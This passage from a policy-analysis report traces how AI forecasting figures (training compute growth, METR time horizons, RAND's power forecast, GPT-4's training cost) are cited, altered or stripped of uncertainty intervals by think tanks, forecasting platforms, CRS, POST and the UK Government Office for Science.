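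Negele and colleagues' advice would be more vulnerable if the trend stopped, so they spend much of a chapter on whether developers might run out of data, electricity, money or ideas. They find no clear bottleneck, warn that the forecasts don't justify a narrow range of dates, and treat AGI in the near term as a "working scenario". Readers who reject this openly stated premise know which later chapters to discount.

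They are less careful with METR's data. They write that if its seven-month doubling time holds, AI will succeed half the time at month-long software tasks by 2031, which might be enough to automate much of AI research. But GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. At the same doubling time, time horizons would reach a working month (167 hours) in early 2029, or in late 2027 at METR's newer doubling time of 131 days. They propose a report modeled on the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which took about a year. At the faster rate, a similar report commissioned in early 2026 would leave Brussels less than a year to act, so it might do better to start with smaller, quicker steps.

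Another of their calculations seems to be off by a factor of five. They cite experts who expect training runs of 10²⁹ FLOP before 2030 and describe this as roughly 1,000 times today's largest run, but it is 200 times Epoch AI's current estimate for Grok 4.

Sarma and colleagues did better at keeping the range and the date. Their reference list shows when Epoch AI updated its trends page and when they consulted it. But they seem to have combined the interval for language models since 2020 with the start date of the longer series on notable models. They also mention in a footnote that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, though he moved it earlier again a month after they published.

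Language models wrote most of the prose in that report, under the researchers' direction. Sarma and colleagues list the recurring mistakes they had to correct. Human intermediaries make the same mistakes but seldom publish such a list, which here includes wrong publication years, confused concepts and claims that sounded more confident than the source.

Their main advice, to prepare for several possible futures, would be sound at either end of any interval in the table. They also want governments to set triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing "multiweek" software projects on its own. That advice is more sensitive to the uncertainty, and they don't give a success rate or say whether to use the central estimate. Suppose a future model's central estimate is 80 hours, or two working weeks, and its interval is as wide in proportion as the one for Claude Opus 4.5, running from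 30 to 340 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, an official who waited for the lower bound to reach 80 hours would act about six months later than one who used the central estimate, while an official who used the upper bound would act nine months earlier.

### How RAND's power forecast spread

Think tanks also make their own forecasts, which other intermediaries borrow. In early 2025 Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim of RAND estimated how much electricity AI would need. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), a newsletter item for policy readers, reduced the forecast to three figures without ranges: AI data centres could need an extra 10 gigawatts (GW) in 2025, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. RAND then immediately listed possible remedies, including simpler permits for power generation.

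In March, Mahmood, Byrd and colleagues (2025) told the White House which energy policies they considered most urgent in *Possible Options for Unlocking and Securing U.S. Energy for AI Production*. Pilz and Heim were among the co-authors, so the people who made the forecast also helped write the advice. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, later cited the forecast in a footnote to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Negele and colleagues attribute the 68 GW to "recent research", though it came from RAND, one of their own publishers. They name the forecasters in a footnote and add that 68 GW is slightly more than Poland's total power capacity.

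Epoch AI's own power forecasts show more of the uncertainty. *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training* projects that the largest individual training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 GW. It also includes a second projection based on past growth in power use, because developers who can't extend training runs further might either build bigger clusters or accept slower growth in compute.

In August 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) also estimated that AI's power demand in the United States could rise from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, as S&P Global reported. If the country had three quarters of the world's AI capacity, 50 GW there would mean about 67 GW worldwide. That is roughly what RAND forecast for 2027, and only a fifth of its figure for 2030. Simpler permits would help under either forecast, but the two would lead a grid operator to build very different amounts.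 Negele and colleagues support RAND's number with another high estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and don't mention the lower estimate from Epoch AI and EPRI in their discussion of power.

### CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory

CSET also publishes data without advice. Its Emerging Technology Observatory website has data on AI research by country, companies' AI activity, the supply chain for advanced chips, and AI laws. CSET staff merge publication records from several databases, remove duplicates and use their own software to identify papers about AI. The documentation for each dataset lists its sources, known limitations and major changes, so users can find out why a number differs from last year's, which they can rarely do from the OECD's notes on its dashboards.

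Like the OECD's dashboards, the Observatory is not a source for training compute or time horizons. Its publication data overlap with the OECD's because both use OpenAlex. If both show a fall in AI papers in the same year, the cause may be a gap in OpenAlex.

### From Foretell to the RAND Forecasting Initiative

CSET started a forecasting platform called Foretell in early 2020 to connect forecasts of measurable, near-term events with the larger questions that policymakers ask. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) explains the method. According to CSET's summary, the paper's example presents three scenarios for the following five years, which differ partly in how tense relations between the United States and China become, and uses crowd forecasts to track the trends behind them.

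On 31 January 2022 Adam Russell, chief scientist at the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a government-funded centre at the University of Maryland, announced that Foretell had joined a larger programme called INFER. In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Russell (2022) told the platform's more than 2,000 forecasters that government policymakers would now define the questions. CSET confirms the handover on its site. RAND took over in February 2024, and the platform became the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). The software company Cultivate Labs worked on the platform throughout. The initiative has since closed, leaving a read-only archive.

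Under RAND, a question began as a request from a researcher or the policymakers they supported. Staff broke it into smaller questions that a crowd could answer and a judge could settle, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). An official who asked whether China could make its own advanced chips might get a forecast of whether a Chinese company would sell a certain machine by a certain date. Even if the forecast were well calibrated, the official would still have to decide how much that machine mattered to China's chipmaking.

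The platform at first averaged people's forecasts, and planned to give more weight later to those with good records. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting* gives the example of three people who put the chance of the 2022 Olympics being cancelled at 80%, 65% and 90%, which makes the crowd forecast about 78%.

Once the answer was known, the platform calculated a Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Olympics went ahead, so the crowd in the example would score 0.78², or 0.61. The person who said 65% would score 0.42, and anyone who said 50% would score 0.25.

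The public leaderboards ranked people by a relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with the crowd. In the Olympics example, the person who said 65% would do well on that measure despite scoring worse than a coin toss. The best-documented result is also relative to the crowd. *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) reports that a group of 50 selected "Pro" forecasters consistently beat the crowd that year. This is good evidence that the platform could identify better forecasters, but not that officials should have relied on the crowd.

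Outsiders could use the archive to test the crowd's accuracy. The platform published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. For each scored question, users can see the outcome and how the crowd's forecast changed over time. They could calculate the crowd's Brier scores and check whether events it considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

Government clients received frequent reports with forecasters' probabilities and reasoning. One RAND team used the platform to study whether China could produce advanced lithography tools, the machines that print circuits on chips, and compared the crowd's answers with those of RAND's analysts. Ying Yi Dang, a fellow at RAND, said the results would inform proposals for US leadership in AI. Members of the public could also sign up for monthly summaries and alerts about notable changes in the crowd's forecast.

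Crowd forecasts also have to compete with an agency's own analysts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* warned that a new programme would have to take agencies' incentives into account, and should complement traditional intelligence analysis, not replace it. It suggested the RAND platform as one possible host for a new government pilot, but that platform has since closed.

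### When several reports rest on one dataset

The reports by Egan, Negele and Sarma all state that training compute is growing at least fourfold a year, and all three use Epoch AI's rate. Their agreement therefore gives an official no extra evidence for it. If the three teams had measured the rate independently, each with an interval of fourfold to sixfold, averaging their results would narrow the interval to roughly 4.4 to 5.6. Because they share a source, the interval stays at fourfold to sixfold, and any error in Epoch AI's rate carries over to all three reports.

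Sarma and colleagues' report shows how shared evidence can look like confirmation. After reviewing forecasts of AGI, they add that "an independent European policy assessment" of the same evidence had found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. RAND published that assessment, and its first author, Maximilian Negele, belongs to the same RAND centre that produced Sarma and colleagues' later report. Two teams can still reason independently from shared evidence, but their agreement does little to confirm that the evidence is right. Elsewhere, Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

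A single report can also make one source look like several. Negele and colleagues usually cite people by surname, so their footnotes credit Sevilla for the growth in compute, Ho for algorithms, Emberson for a comparison of GPT models and Wynroe for a review of AGI forecasts, although all four pieces came from Epoch AI. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, is also among the experts who expect training runs of 10²⁹ FLOP before 2030. Eli Lifland is behind two sources as well, as a founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety and a co-author of *AI 2027*. A policymaker who counts footnotes will therefore greatly overestimate how many independent sources agree.

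Some people also work with several of these organisations. Heim wrote an early paper on compute trends with Sevilla, helped to make RAND's power forecast, signed RAND's comments to the White House and reviewed Egan's report before publication. Another of Egan's reviewers, Romeo Dean, co-wrote *AI 2027*. Egan worked in the Australian prime minister's department, so he knows what officials need from a report. Researchers also give some of this advice to politicians in person. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts from RAND and other institutions met Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu in January 2026 to discuss warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" policies, which are worth adopting however AI develops.

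Some of the funding also comes from the same source. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, supported Egan's report, paid to start INFER, gave CSET its founding grant and has been a major funder of Epoch AI. CNAS states that it keeps sole control over its publications, and RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. A shared funder may affect which questions get studied, though it doesn't make a growth rate wrong. A foundation worried about advanced AI is likely to pay for work on how soon it will arrive.

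These connections could make the advice better. Someone who has estimated training compute knows how rough the numbers are, and can stop a colleague from treating a guess as a measurement. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for his comments, and their report mentions his change of mind. They also thank Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of rapid change, so they didn't consult only people who expect AGI soon. But at least two of the reviewers of Egan's report knew the data well, and it still went out with two doubling times and no intervals. Expert reviewers may focus on whether the argument holds, and the missing intervals mostly didn't affect that.

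Sarma and colleagues recommend that influential forecasting models be tested by people independent of both the teams that built them and the organisations whose futures the models predict. They also urge governments and philanthropists to pay for more evaluation of AI's abilities, and list METR, Epoch AI and RAND among the organisations already doing some. The funding recommendation may well be right, but it would send money to RAND, which published the report, and to METR and Epoch AI, two of its main sources of data. An official who wants a second opinion on Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training compute is growing would learn more from a team that estimated the compute from scratch.

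## How parliamentary and government briefing services use the data

Parliamentary research services explain a subject and set out the options for the members they serve but, unlike think tanks, don't recommend which policy to choose. Politicians of any party can therefore quote their briefings, and both sides of a debate can cite the same figure.

### Who asks, who checks and how long a briefing can be

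The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress and works only for Congress. Members, committees and their staff send it questions and get confidential answers. Its analysts also write reports for all of Congress, from two-page briefs to long studies, and the public has been able to read these on an official website since 2018. Managers review each draft for accuracy and balance.

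The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) serves both Houses of Parliament. Its best-known product, the POSTnote, is usually about four pages long. The author reads the research, interviews people in universities, companies, government and charities, and sends the draft to outside experts. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) answers questions from members of the European Parliament and publishes documents ranging from one-page notes to full studies. It updates its briefings on proposed EU laws as each law moves through Parliament, and numbers the editions.

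The UK Government Office for Science works inside the executive, under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. Its readers are mostly civil servants developing policy, so it can tell them how to use its findings.

A four-page note is too short to explain how Epoch AI grades its estimates or how METR fits its curves. Neutrality rules don't help much either, because they stop an author from favouring a policy, and a time horizon of "12 hours" doesn't favour one. A reviewer looking for bias therefore has no reason to ask for the uncertainty interval, though an outside expert who knows the data might.

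### CRS and its version numbers

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Congressional Research Service (CRS) analyst Laurie Harris, has a one-page summary and 27 pages of text. It attributes arguments to "proponents" and "opponents" of regulation and ends with options for Congress instead of recommendations. CRS covers chips and data centres in a separate brief and the Chinese developer DeepSeek in another.

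Harris uses AI data to illustrate the argument of opponents of new rules, who fear that the United States could lose its lead. Harris cites "one academic analysis" finding that the country "still leads in producing top AI models" while China is closing the gap in performance. Only a footnote identifies the analysis as Stanford's AI Index, with the month, page and a link, so a staff member who copies the sentence without the footnote omits Stanford's name. Neither the sentence nor the footnote mentions Epoch AI, which supplied the Index's counts of notable models.

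The sentence is still accurate because Harris quoted the Index's heading and left out the counts, which Epoch AI has since revised. The United States still leads, but a briefing that printed the first count for China would now badly understate Chinese output. Without the counts, however, a legislator can't tell how large the American lead is.

CRS numbers the versions of each report. The file name of Harris's report ends in ".3", so it is apparently the third version, although the cover shows only the date, 4 June 2025. Two readers can use the version number to check that they have the same text. The number doesn't show what changed, and even a small correction can raise it. EveryCRSReport.com, an independent archive, compares versions of many reports and marks the words that CRS added and deleted.

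Readers also can't tell how old the data is from a report's version number. Epoch AI can revise a count several times while the CRS report that relies on it stays at version 3, and an analyst may publish version 4 to add a new law but leave an old figure in place. When writing about legislation, Harris puts the date in the sentence, for example by stating that fewer than 30 AI bills had become law "as of May 2025". The date then stays with the number even if someone copies the sentence into another document.

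### The evidence in the UK's AI Scenarios 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. Progress slows in two of them (Slow Burn and Open Frontier), continues in two (Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy) and accelerates sharply in Take-Off. Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wants every department to use the scenarios as "a shared baseline". This would stop the Treasury and the health department from unknowingly planning for different futures, but a mistake in the report could then affect several departments' plans at once.

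The Office directly cites the groups that produce the data. Its reference list has 11 entries under Epoch AI's name and several more under the names of Epoch AI researchers. British officials therefore get the data through one fewer intermediary than readers of the CRS report, but some of the figures they receive still differ from the originals.

| Claim in *AI Scenarios 2030* | Source it names | What it keeps | What it loses or changes |
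|---|---|---|---|
| AI's task length rose from 4 minutes to 12 hours | METR | The success rate, both dates and the kind of task | The interval |
| Task length doubles about every 7 months | METR | The word "approximately" | The period covered, and the newer estimate of 131 days |
| Training compute grows "more than 400%" a year | Two Epoch AI researchers | The starting year, 2010 | Fourfold growth becomes more than fivefold, and "notable" models become "AI models" |
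| Public text may run out before 2030 | Epoch AI | The word "may" | Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 |

The Office explains that the 12-hour figure applies to software tasks at a success rate of about 50%, and warns that it doesn't imply the same autonomy in other kinds of work. But it gives no uncertainty interval. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and notes that its intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, which would mean a range of 6 to 24 hours. When METR used only its private tasks, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public tasks.

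For many departments, the type of task matters even more. According to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen. If that gap still held, a 12-hour horizon for software would correspond to about 7 to 18 minutes for screen-based work. A department that wants AI to process applications in an old computer system should probably plan around the screen-based horizon.

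The date attached to the 12-hour figure is also slightly misleading. The Office gives the figure "as of February 2026", when METR first published a result for Claude Opus 4.6. But 12 hours is the value after METR's correction in March, and an official who wrote down the estimate in February could have recorded as much as 15 hours. By the time the scenarios came out on 15 June, METR had also added a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

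The two claims about task length are inconsistent. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is 180-fold, or about 7.5 doublings. Over the 23 months from March 2024 to February 2026, that is about one doubling every three months. At the seven-month rate, 4 minutes would have grown to only 39 minutes. A rate calculated from two models is less reliable than one fitted to many, so three months may be too fast. But seven months is too slow for recent years, and METR's newer estimate had been public for more than four months when the scenarios appeared.

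The difference between doubling times affects planning. If the time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) in early 2027 if the horizon doubled every three months, and in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven. In the two Government Office for Science scenarios where progress continues, AI systems of 2030 complete software tasks that take an expert "a month or longer". Even at the slower rate, the trend would by then have reached about a year of full-time work. The scenarios' version of continued progress therefore seems cautious, although the Office says they draw on several kinds of evidence and expert judgement and don't simply extend METR's trend.

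The compute claim looks like a mistake in converting a growth multiple to a percentage. According to the title of the Epoch AI article that the Office cites, training compute has been doubling roughly every six months. That is about fourfold growth a year, an increase of about 300%. An increase of "more than 400%" would be more than fivefold growth, above even the top of Epoch AI's interval for notable models (4.6-fold).

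Another passage also seems to use "today" for an earlier date. The Office writes that the performance of leading chip clusters doubles every 10 months, so clusters could be up to 20 times more powerful than today's by 2028. But at that rate, performance would increase only eightfold from June 2026 to the end of 2028. A 20-fold increase takes about 43 months, so the comparison was probably with clusters from mid-2025 or earlier. The source given for one assumption behind the high-adoption scenarios, that training will keep getting more efficient, is "Epoch AI, 2026f", but the reference list stops at 2026e.

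Checking the UK scenarios against the OECD's would provide less reassurance than it might seem. Hamish Hobbs, lead author of the OECD's paper on AI in 2030, was one of the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the British report, which also lists his paper in its references. Both publications rely on METR and Epoch AI.

### Likelihood and updating in the UK scenarios

The Office rules estimates of likelihood out of scope. It argues that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which more data or probability calculations can't resolve. Yet the report includes several predictions outside the scenarios. For example, one of its key findings is that gains from AI "are expected to become the main source" of the UK's continued productivity growth. That is hard to reconcile with Slow Burn, in which AI boosts the economy only minimally. The team seems to have considered Slow Burn unlikely, and an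 estimate of its likelihood would have helped departments.

As with the OECD's scenarios, readers have to supply their own probabilities, and the way the British report groups its scenarios can influence their estimates. A reader who considers the five scenarios equally likely gives Take-Off a 20% chance, while one who gives equal weight to slower, continued and accelerating progress gives it 33%.

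Departments can also leave out the scenarios they find less relevant. The report includes a case study in which the Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This makes sense for finding where advanced AI would strain the health service, but it can't show whether the service would waste money by preparing for AI that arrives late. Another department could use only the two slow scenarios, and both departments could truthfully say they had worked from the shared baseline.

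The Office has updated the scenarios once. The first set dates from 2023, but the public didn't see it until April 2025. An annex to the new report matches each scenario with its closest predecessor and explains what changed, which is more than the AI Index does for its counts of notable models. But the annex isn't fully reliable, since it says the score for access to AI in Slow Burn rose from 1 to 2, while the scenario itself gives a 3.

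Scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable either. The Office scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5 relative to the present, so even a 1 for capability means AI much better than today's. The Office lowered the capability score of the scenario now called Open Frontier from 3 to 1, changing the scenario from continued progress to a slowdown. A chart of the old and new scores would make it look as if the Office now expected less capable AI, although three years of rapid progress had raised the starting point.

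The Office recommends more modelling and tracking of trends, and its foresight team offers to help departments apply the scenarios. But the report gives no date for a third edition, so departments have to decide for themselves when the baseline is out of date. They could use METR's results as one signal. In the slow scenarios, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that take an expert days, and METR's 12-hour horizon was already equal to a day and a half of expert work.

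### A Federal Reserve note and a congressional hearing charter

Briefings also come from offices that don't specialise in technology. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, compared countries' AI resources for the US Federal Reserve's series of short staff notes. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), a nine-page charter, prepared members of Congress for a hearing on the risks of AI. Both used an outside estimate of computing power, and the charter's came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018).

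| | Federal Reserve staff note | House hearing charter |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 October 2025 | 18 October 2023 |
| Figure | The United States has 74% of high-end AI compute | Training compute grew 300,000,000% from 2012 to 2017 |
| Source | Epoch AI's dataset of chip clusters | OpenAI's analysis |
| Date given for the source | Accessed 25 August 2025 | "n.d." (no date) |
| Age of the newest data | About three months | About six years |
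| Limits stated by the source | The dataset covers 10–20% of capacity | Estimates aim to be right within a factor of 2–3 |
| What readers get | The coverage, in a note under the chart | No limits, and growth ten times too high |

Haag's 74% is the American share of the clusters in Epoch AI's dataset, which contains only those its researchers know about. If the dataset included 20% of the capacity in the United States and most other countries but only 10% of China's, adjusting for the missing clusters would lower the American share from 74% to 65% and raise China's from 14% to 25%. Haag has reason to take such a gap seriously, since an appendix to the note calls the indicators of Chinese capacity "unreliable" and mentions smuggled chips. But the main text presents the 74% as a share of "global high-end AI compute", and readers learn only from the note under the chart that the data leave out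 at least four fifths of it.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the research paper behind the dataset, gives almost the same shares and adds that a supercomputer's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many customers rent computing power remotely. Haag writes of the United States "controlling" its share.

MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a page from a bank's newsletter, states that the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute" without stating the data's coverage. It lists Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve as if they were independent sources, and labels the data "2025-26 estimates", although Haag's data end in July 2025. The Government Office for Science cites Haag's Federal Reserve note for the claim that only American or Chinese labs have the resources to achieve AGI in the next five years, but Haag doesn't discuss AGI. The Office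 also credits the Federal Reserve Board, although the note's disclaimer says the views are those of staff.

The warning about the data's coverage changed even within the Federal Reserve. Haag put the dataset's coverage at 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A second staff note, published in February (Federal Reserve, 2026), used Epoch AI's data to show countries' planned computing capacity up to 2030. According to its data page (Federal Reserve, 2026), the AI supercomputer figures represent 10 to 20 percent of "existing global computing capacity", which readers could easily take to mean that AI supercomputers make up 10–20% of all the world's computing power.

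The mistake in the House charter is simpler. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition system, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. That is an increase of about 30,000,000%, but the charter has an extra zero, which makes the increase three million-fold.

Uncertainty in the original estimates can't explain the difference. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two to three, according to the method section of *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Even if it had overestimated AlexNet's compute by a factor of three and underestimated AlphaGo Zero's by the same factor, the true growth would have been 2.7 million-fold, still less than the charter's figure.

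The charter also applies the growth to "the current most advanced models", although OpenAI published its analysis on 16 May 2018 and AlphaGo Zero was six years old when the committee met. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from the end of 2017 until the hearing, it would have grown another 1.6 million-fold. At Epoch AI's slower rate for notable models, it would have grown about 3,700-fold.

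A date in the footnote would have alerted readers to the problem and helped them identify the version. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes an earlier wording of OpenAI's post, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute and 18 months for Moore's Law. OpenAI later changed these to 3.4 months and two years. Both versions give the same 300,000-fold growth, so the extra zero in the charter didn't come from the revision.

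The charter has at least one other mistake. It says "seven major AI companies" had made safety commitments to the White House but names only six. The House Science Committee lists the charter on its hearing page. Unlike a CRS report, the charter has no version number, and a committee has little reason to reissue a background paper after the hearing.

The charter's argument was that advanced AI had become so expensive to train that talent and innovation were concentrating in a few large companies. The extra zero didn't affect this argument, because a 300,000-fold increase supports it as well as a three million-fold one. A member who agreed with the conclusion therefore had no particular reason to check the number.

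## The cost of training GPT-4, followed from estimate to congressional briefing

A number can mislead readers even when every intermediary copies it correctly. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service's two-page briefing for Congress, *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence*, put the training cost of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at less than $5.6 million and that of OpenAI's GPT-4 at around $79 million. The $79 million figure came from Stanford's AI Index, which got it from Epoch AI. The briefing doesn't explain that this figure is an estimate of what OpenAI would have paid to rent the chips for GPT-4's final training run.

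### Two ways to price a training run

OpenAI hasn't published an account of what GPT-4 cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) explains how Epoch AI estimates such costs from outside. The AI Index supported the study with a grant, and two of its authors, Loredana Fattorini and Nestor Maslej, worked on the Index at Stanford.

The simpler of their two methods treats the developer as a customer of a cloud company:

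training cost = rental price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues took the price of a chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) from the cloud company the developer had most likely used, which for OpenAI was Microsoft. They used the rate for customers who commit to three years, because cloud companies had quoted them prices well below the public list. This method gives an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4.

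The other method treats the developer as the owner of the hardware, and charges the training run for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. This is the amortised cost. AI chips lose value as better ones come out, at an assumed 28% a year:

value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortised cost = value at start × 0.32 × (chip-hours / 8,760) + energy

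The purchase price is per chip and includes a share of the servers and networking. A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 × ln 10). The energy term is the price of electricity multiplied by the amount the chips, servers and cooling use.

For GPT-4, the amortised cost is $40 million, although Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The amortised cost can be roughly reconstructed from the purchase price. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If the run took three months and the chips, reportedly Nvidia A100s, had become available in August 2020, the hardware would have been 1.75 years old at the start of the run and worth 57% of its price, or $455 million. Over the three months it would have lost another 8% of that value, or $37 million, and electricity would add a few million more. The method attributes the rest of the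 $800 million to OpenAI's other uses of the hardware.

For models trained on chips like Nvidia's, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval for the amortised cost of 0.3 to 4 times their estimate. For GPT-4, that is $12 million to $160 million. The true interval is probably wider, because Epoch AI grades its estimate of GPT-4's compute as Speculative. Cottier and colleagues warned in the main text of the paper's first version that such estimates were accurate only to within a factor of three to four. The revised version gives these numbers only in an appendix.

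The paper gives no interval for the cloud method, but both methods rely on the same estimate of chip-hours, which has a stated uncertainty of a factor of three. That uncertainty alone would turn the $79 million estimate into a range of $26 million to $237 million.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortised method for frontier models because the developers usually own their hardware or negotiate private deals. Cloud estimates are about twice as high on average. The few known costs don't show which method is more accurate. Meta's records for OPT-175B imply a cost of $1.98 million. The cloud method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million, so both were too low. The likely cost of BLOOM, about $1.2 million, fell between the two estimates. The methods give similar growth rates, 2.4-fold a year for amortised costs and 2.5-fold for cloud costs, so an official who only wants to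 know how fast costs are rising can use either.

Both estimates cover only the final training run. Developers also use chips for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, which Cottier and colleagues think bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They therefore estimate GPT-4's amortised hardware cost over its whole development at $90 million. In the four models they studied closely, hardware made up 47–64% of development costs and research staff most of the rest. At those shares, GPT-4's full development would have cost roughly $140 million to $190 million, excluding the cost of acquiring training data and building the data centre.

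*Report on frontier model training*, a post on an online forum, separately estimates that renting the hardware on a long contract for GPT-4's final training run would cost about $60 million, and buying it about $500 million. Its author preferred to count everything a company has to invest, and put GPT-4's total cost at $500 million. Published estimates of GPT-4's cost range from $40 million to $800 million, mostly because they count different things.

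### The estimate in three editions of the AI Index

The AI Index published the cloud estimate in April 2024, before the paper came out. One of the top takeaways in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024) is that GPT-4 used "an estimated $78 million worth of compute", which the report credits to "AI Index estimates". In the research chapter, Stanford HAI explains that Epoch AI did the analysis, led by Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman. The chart gives the cost as $78,352,034, although even the first digit is uncertain.

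A year later the figure for GPT-4 was $79 million, a difference of only about 1%. HAI doesn't explain the change. A new inflation adjustment can't account for all the revisions, because the estimate for the original transformer model fell from $930 to $670.

The 2025 AI Index describes the estimate fairly well, though it doesn't give a range. It credits Epoch AI in the text and under the chart, links to the paper, and explains that the costs are based on cloud rental prices and adjusted for inflation. An appendix adds that some developers bought their hardware, so their true costs "may vary".

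Epoch AI explains in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), its website summary of the paper, that the cloud method overestimates the cost of many frontier models. Readers of the Index are likely to get the opposite impression, that $79 million is too low, because one page earlier HAI reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The two figures may not conflict. Altman's would fit the estimate of $140 million to $190 million for the whole development, but he may have been counting something else.

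HAI could have switched to the amortised costs in 2025, since the paper recommended them and gave them for 41 frontier models, compared with 36 for the cloud method. HAI probably kept the cloud method so that readers could compare the new edition with the previous one.

Stanford HAI's 2026 report has no section on training costs in its research chapter, unlike the two previous editions. A lack of data is a likely reason. In 2025, HAI had already written that companies were disclosing less about training, and that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was one of the few 2024 models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate.

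Officials can still get newer figures from Epoch AI's database, but these are amortised costs. A 2026 dashboard by the commentator Dror Poleg uses this series and shows that the most expensive training run in the database cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, or about $400 million compared with $40 million. Anyone who compared the $400 million with the Index's $79 million for GPT-4 would think that the cost had risen only fivefold.

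### From the Index to Congress

Laurie Harris, who also wrote the CRS report on regulating AI, wrote in a parenthesis that GPT-4's training costs "have been estimated at around $79 million". The words link to the research chapter of the 2025 Index, but as in the earlier report, the sentence doesn't mention Stanford or Epoch AI.

| | Epoch AI's paper (2024) | AI Index (2025 edition) | CRS briefing (July 2025) |
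|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's cost | $40 million amortised; cloud estimate on a chart | $79 million | "around $79 million" |
| Method | Both methods, with formulas | Cloud rental prices | Not given |
| Range | 0.3 to 4 times the amortised cost; none for the cloud method | None | None |
| Costs left out | Staff, experiments, data, buildings | Appendix warns that true costs may vary | Discussed only for DeepSeek |
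| Inflation | 2023 dollars | Adjusted, with no year beside the figure | Not mentioned |
| Who made the estimate | Epoch AI, with Stanford co-authors | Names Epoch AI and links to the paper | Link to the Index chapter |
| Altman's statement | Not used | More than $100 million | Not used |

### Whether the comparison with DeepSeek is fair

The Congressional Research Service rightly told Congress that people disputed DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. It reports that some analysts questioned comparisons with other models because the figure covered only renting chips, whereas buying them would have cost tens of millions. It also attributes the figure to DeepSeek's own technical paper and calls the company's low costs "purported".

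The $5.6 million figure is plausible for chip rental. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, for example, $5.6 million would pay for 2.8 million chip-hours, enough to run all of them for 57 days.

But GPT-4's $79 million is also a rental estimate, so the analysts' objection doesn't apply to the briefing's comparison, though it is a good reason not to compare $5.6 million with everything OpenAI spent. Readers can't tell, because the briefing explains what DeepSeek's figure covers but not what GPT-4's covers. A careful legislator would probably assume that the $79 million includes buying the chips and wrongly dismiss the comparison.

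The ratio between the two models' costs depends on whether both figures measure the same thing:

| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Ratio | Same kind of cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $79 million, cloud rental | $5.6 million, rental | 14 | Yes |
| $40 million, amortised | $5.6 million, rental | 7 | No |
| $40 million, amortised | $2.8 million, if owning also halves DeepSeek's cost | 14 | Roughly |
| More than $100 million, Altman's statement | $5.6 million, rental | about 18 or more | Unclear |
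| $800 million, buying the hardware | $5.6 million, rental | 143 | No |
| $800 million, buying the hardware | $20–90 million, buying the chips | 9–40 | Roughly |

Changing the method for GPT-4 alone halves the ratio, while changing it for both models leaves the ratio at about 14. The $2.8 million is only an illustration, since it comes from applying the average gap between the two methods to a model that Cottier and colleagues didn't study. The last row uses a range of $20 million to $90 million for the analysts' "tens of millions".

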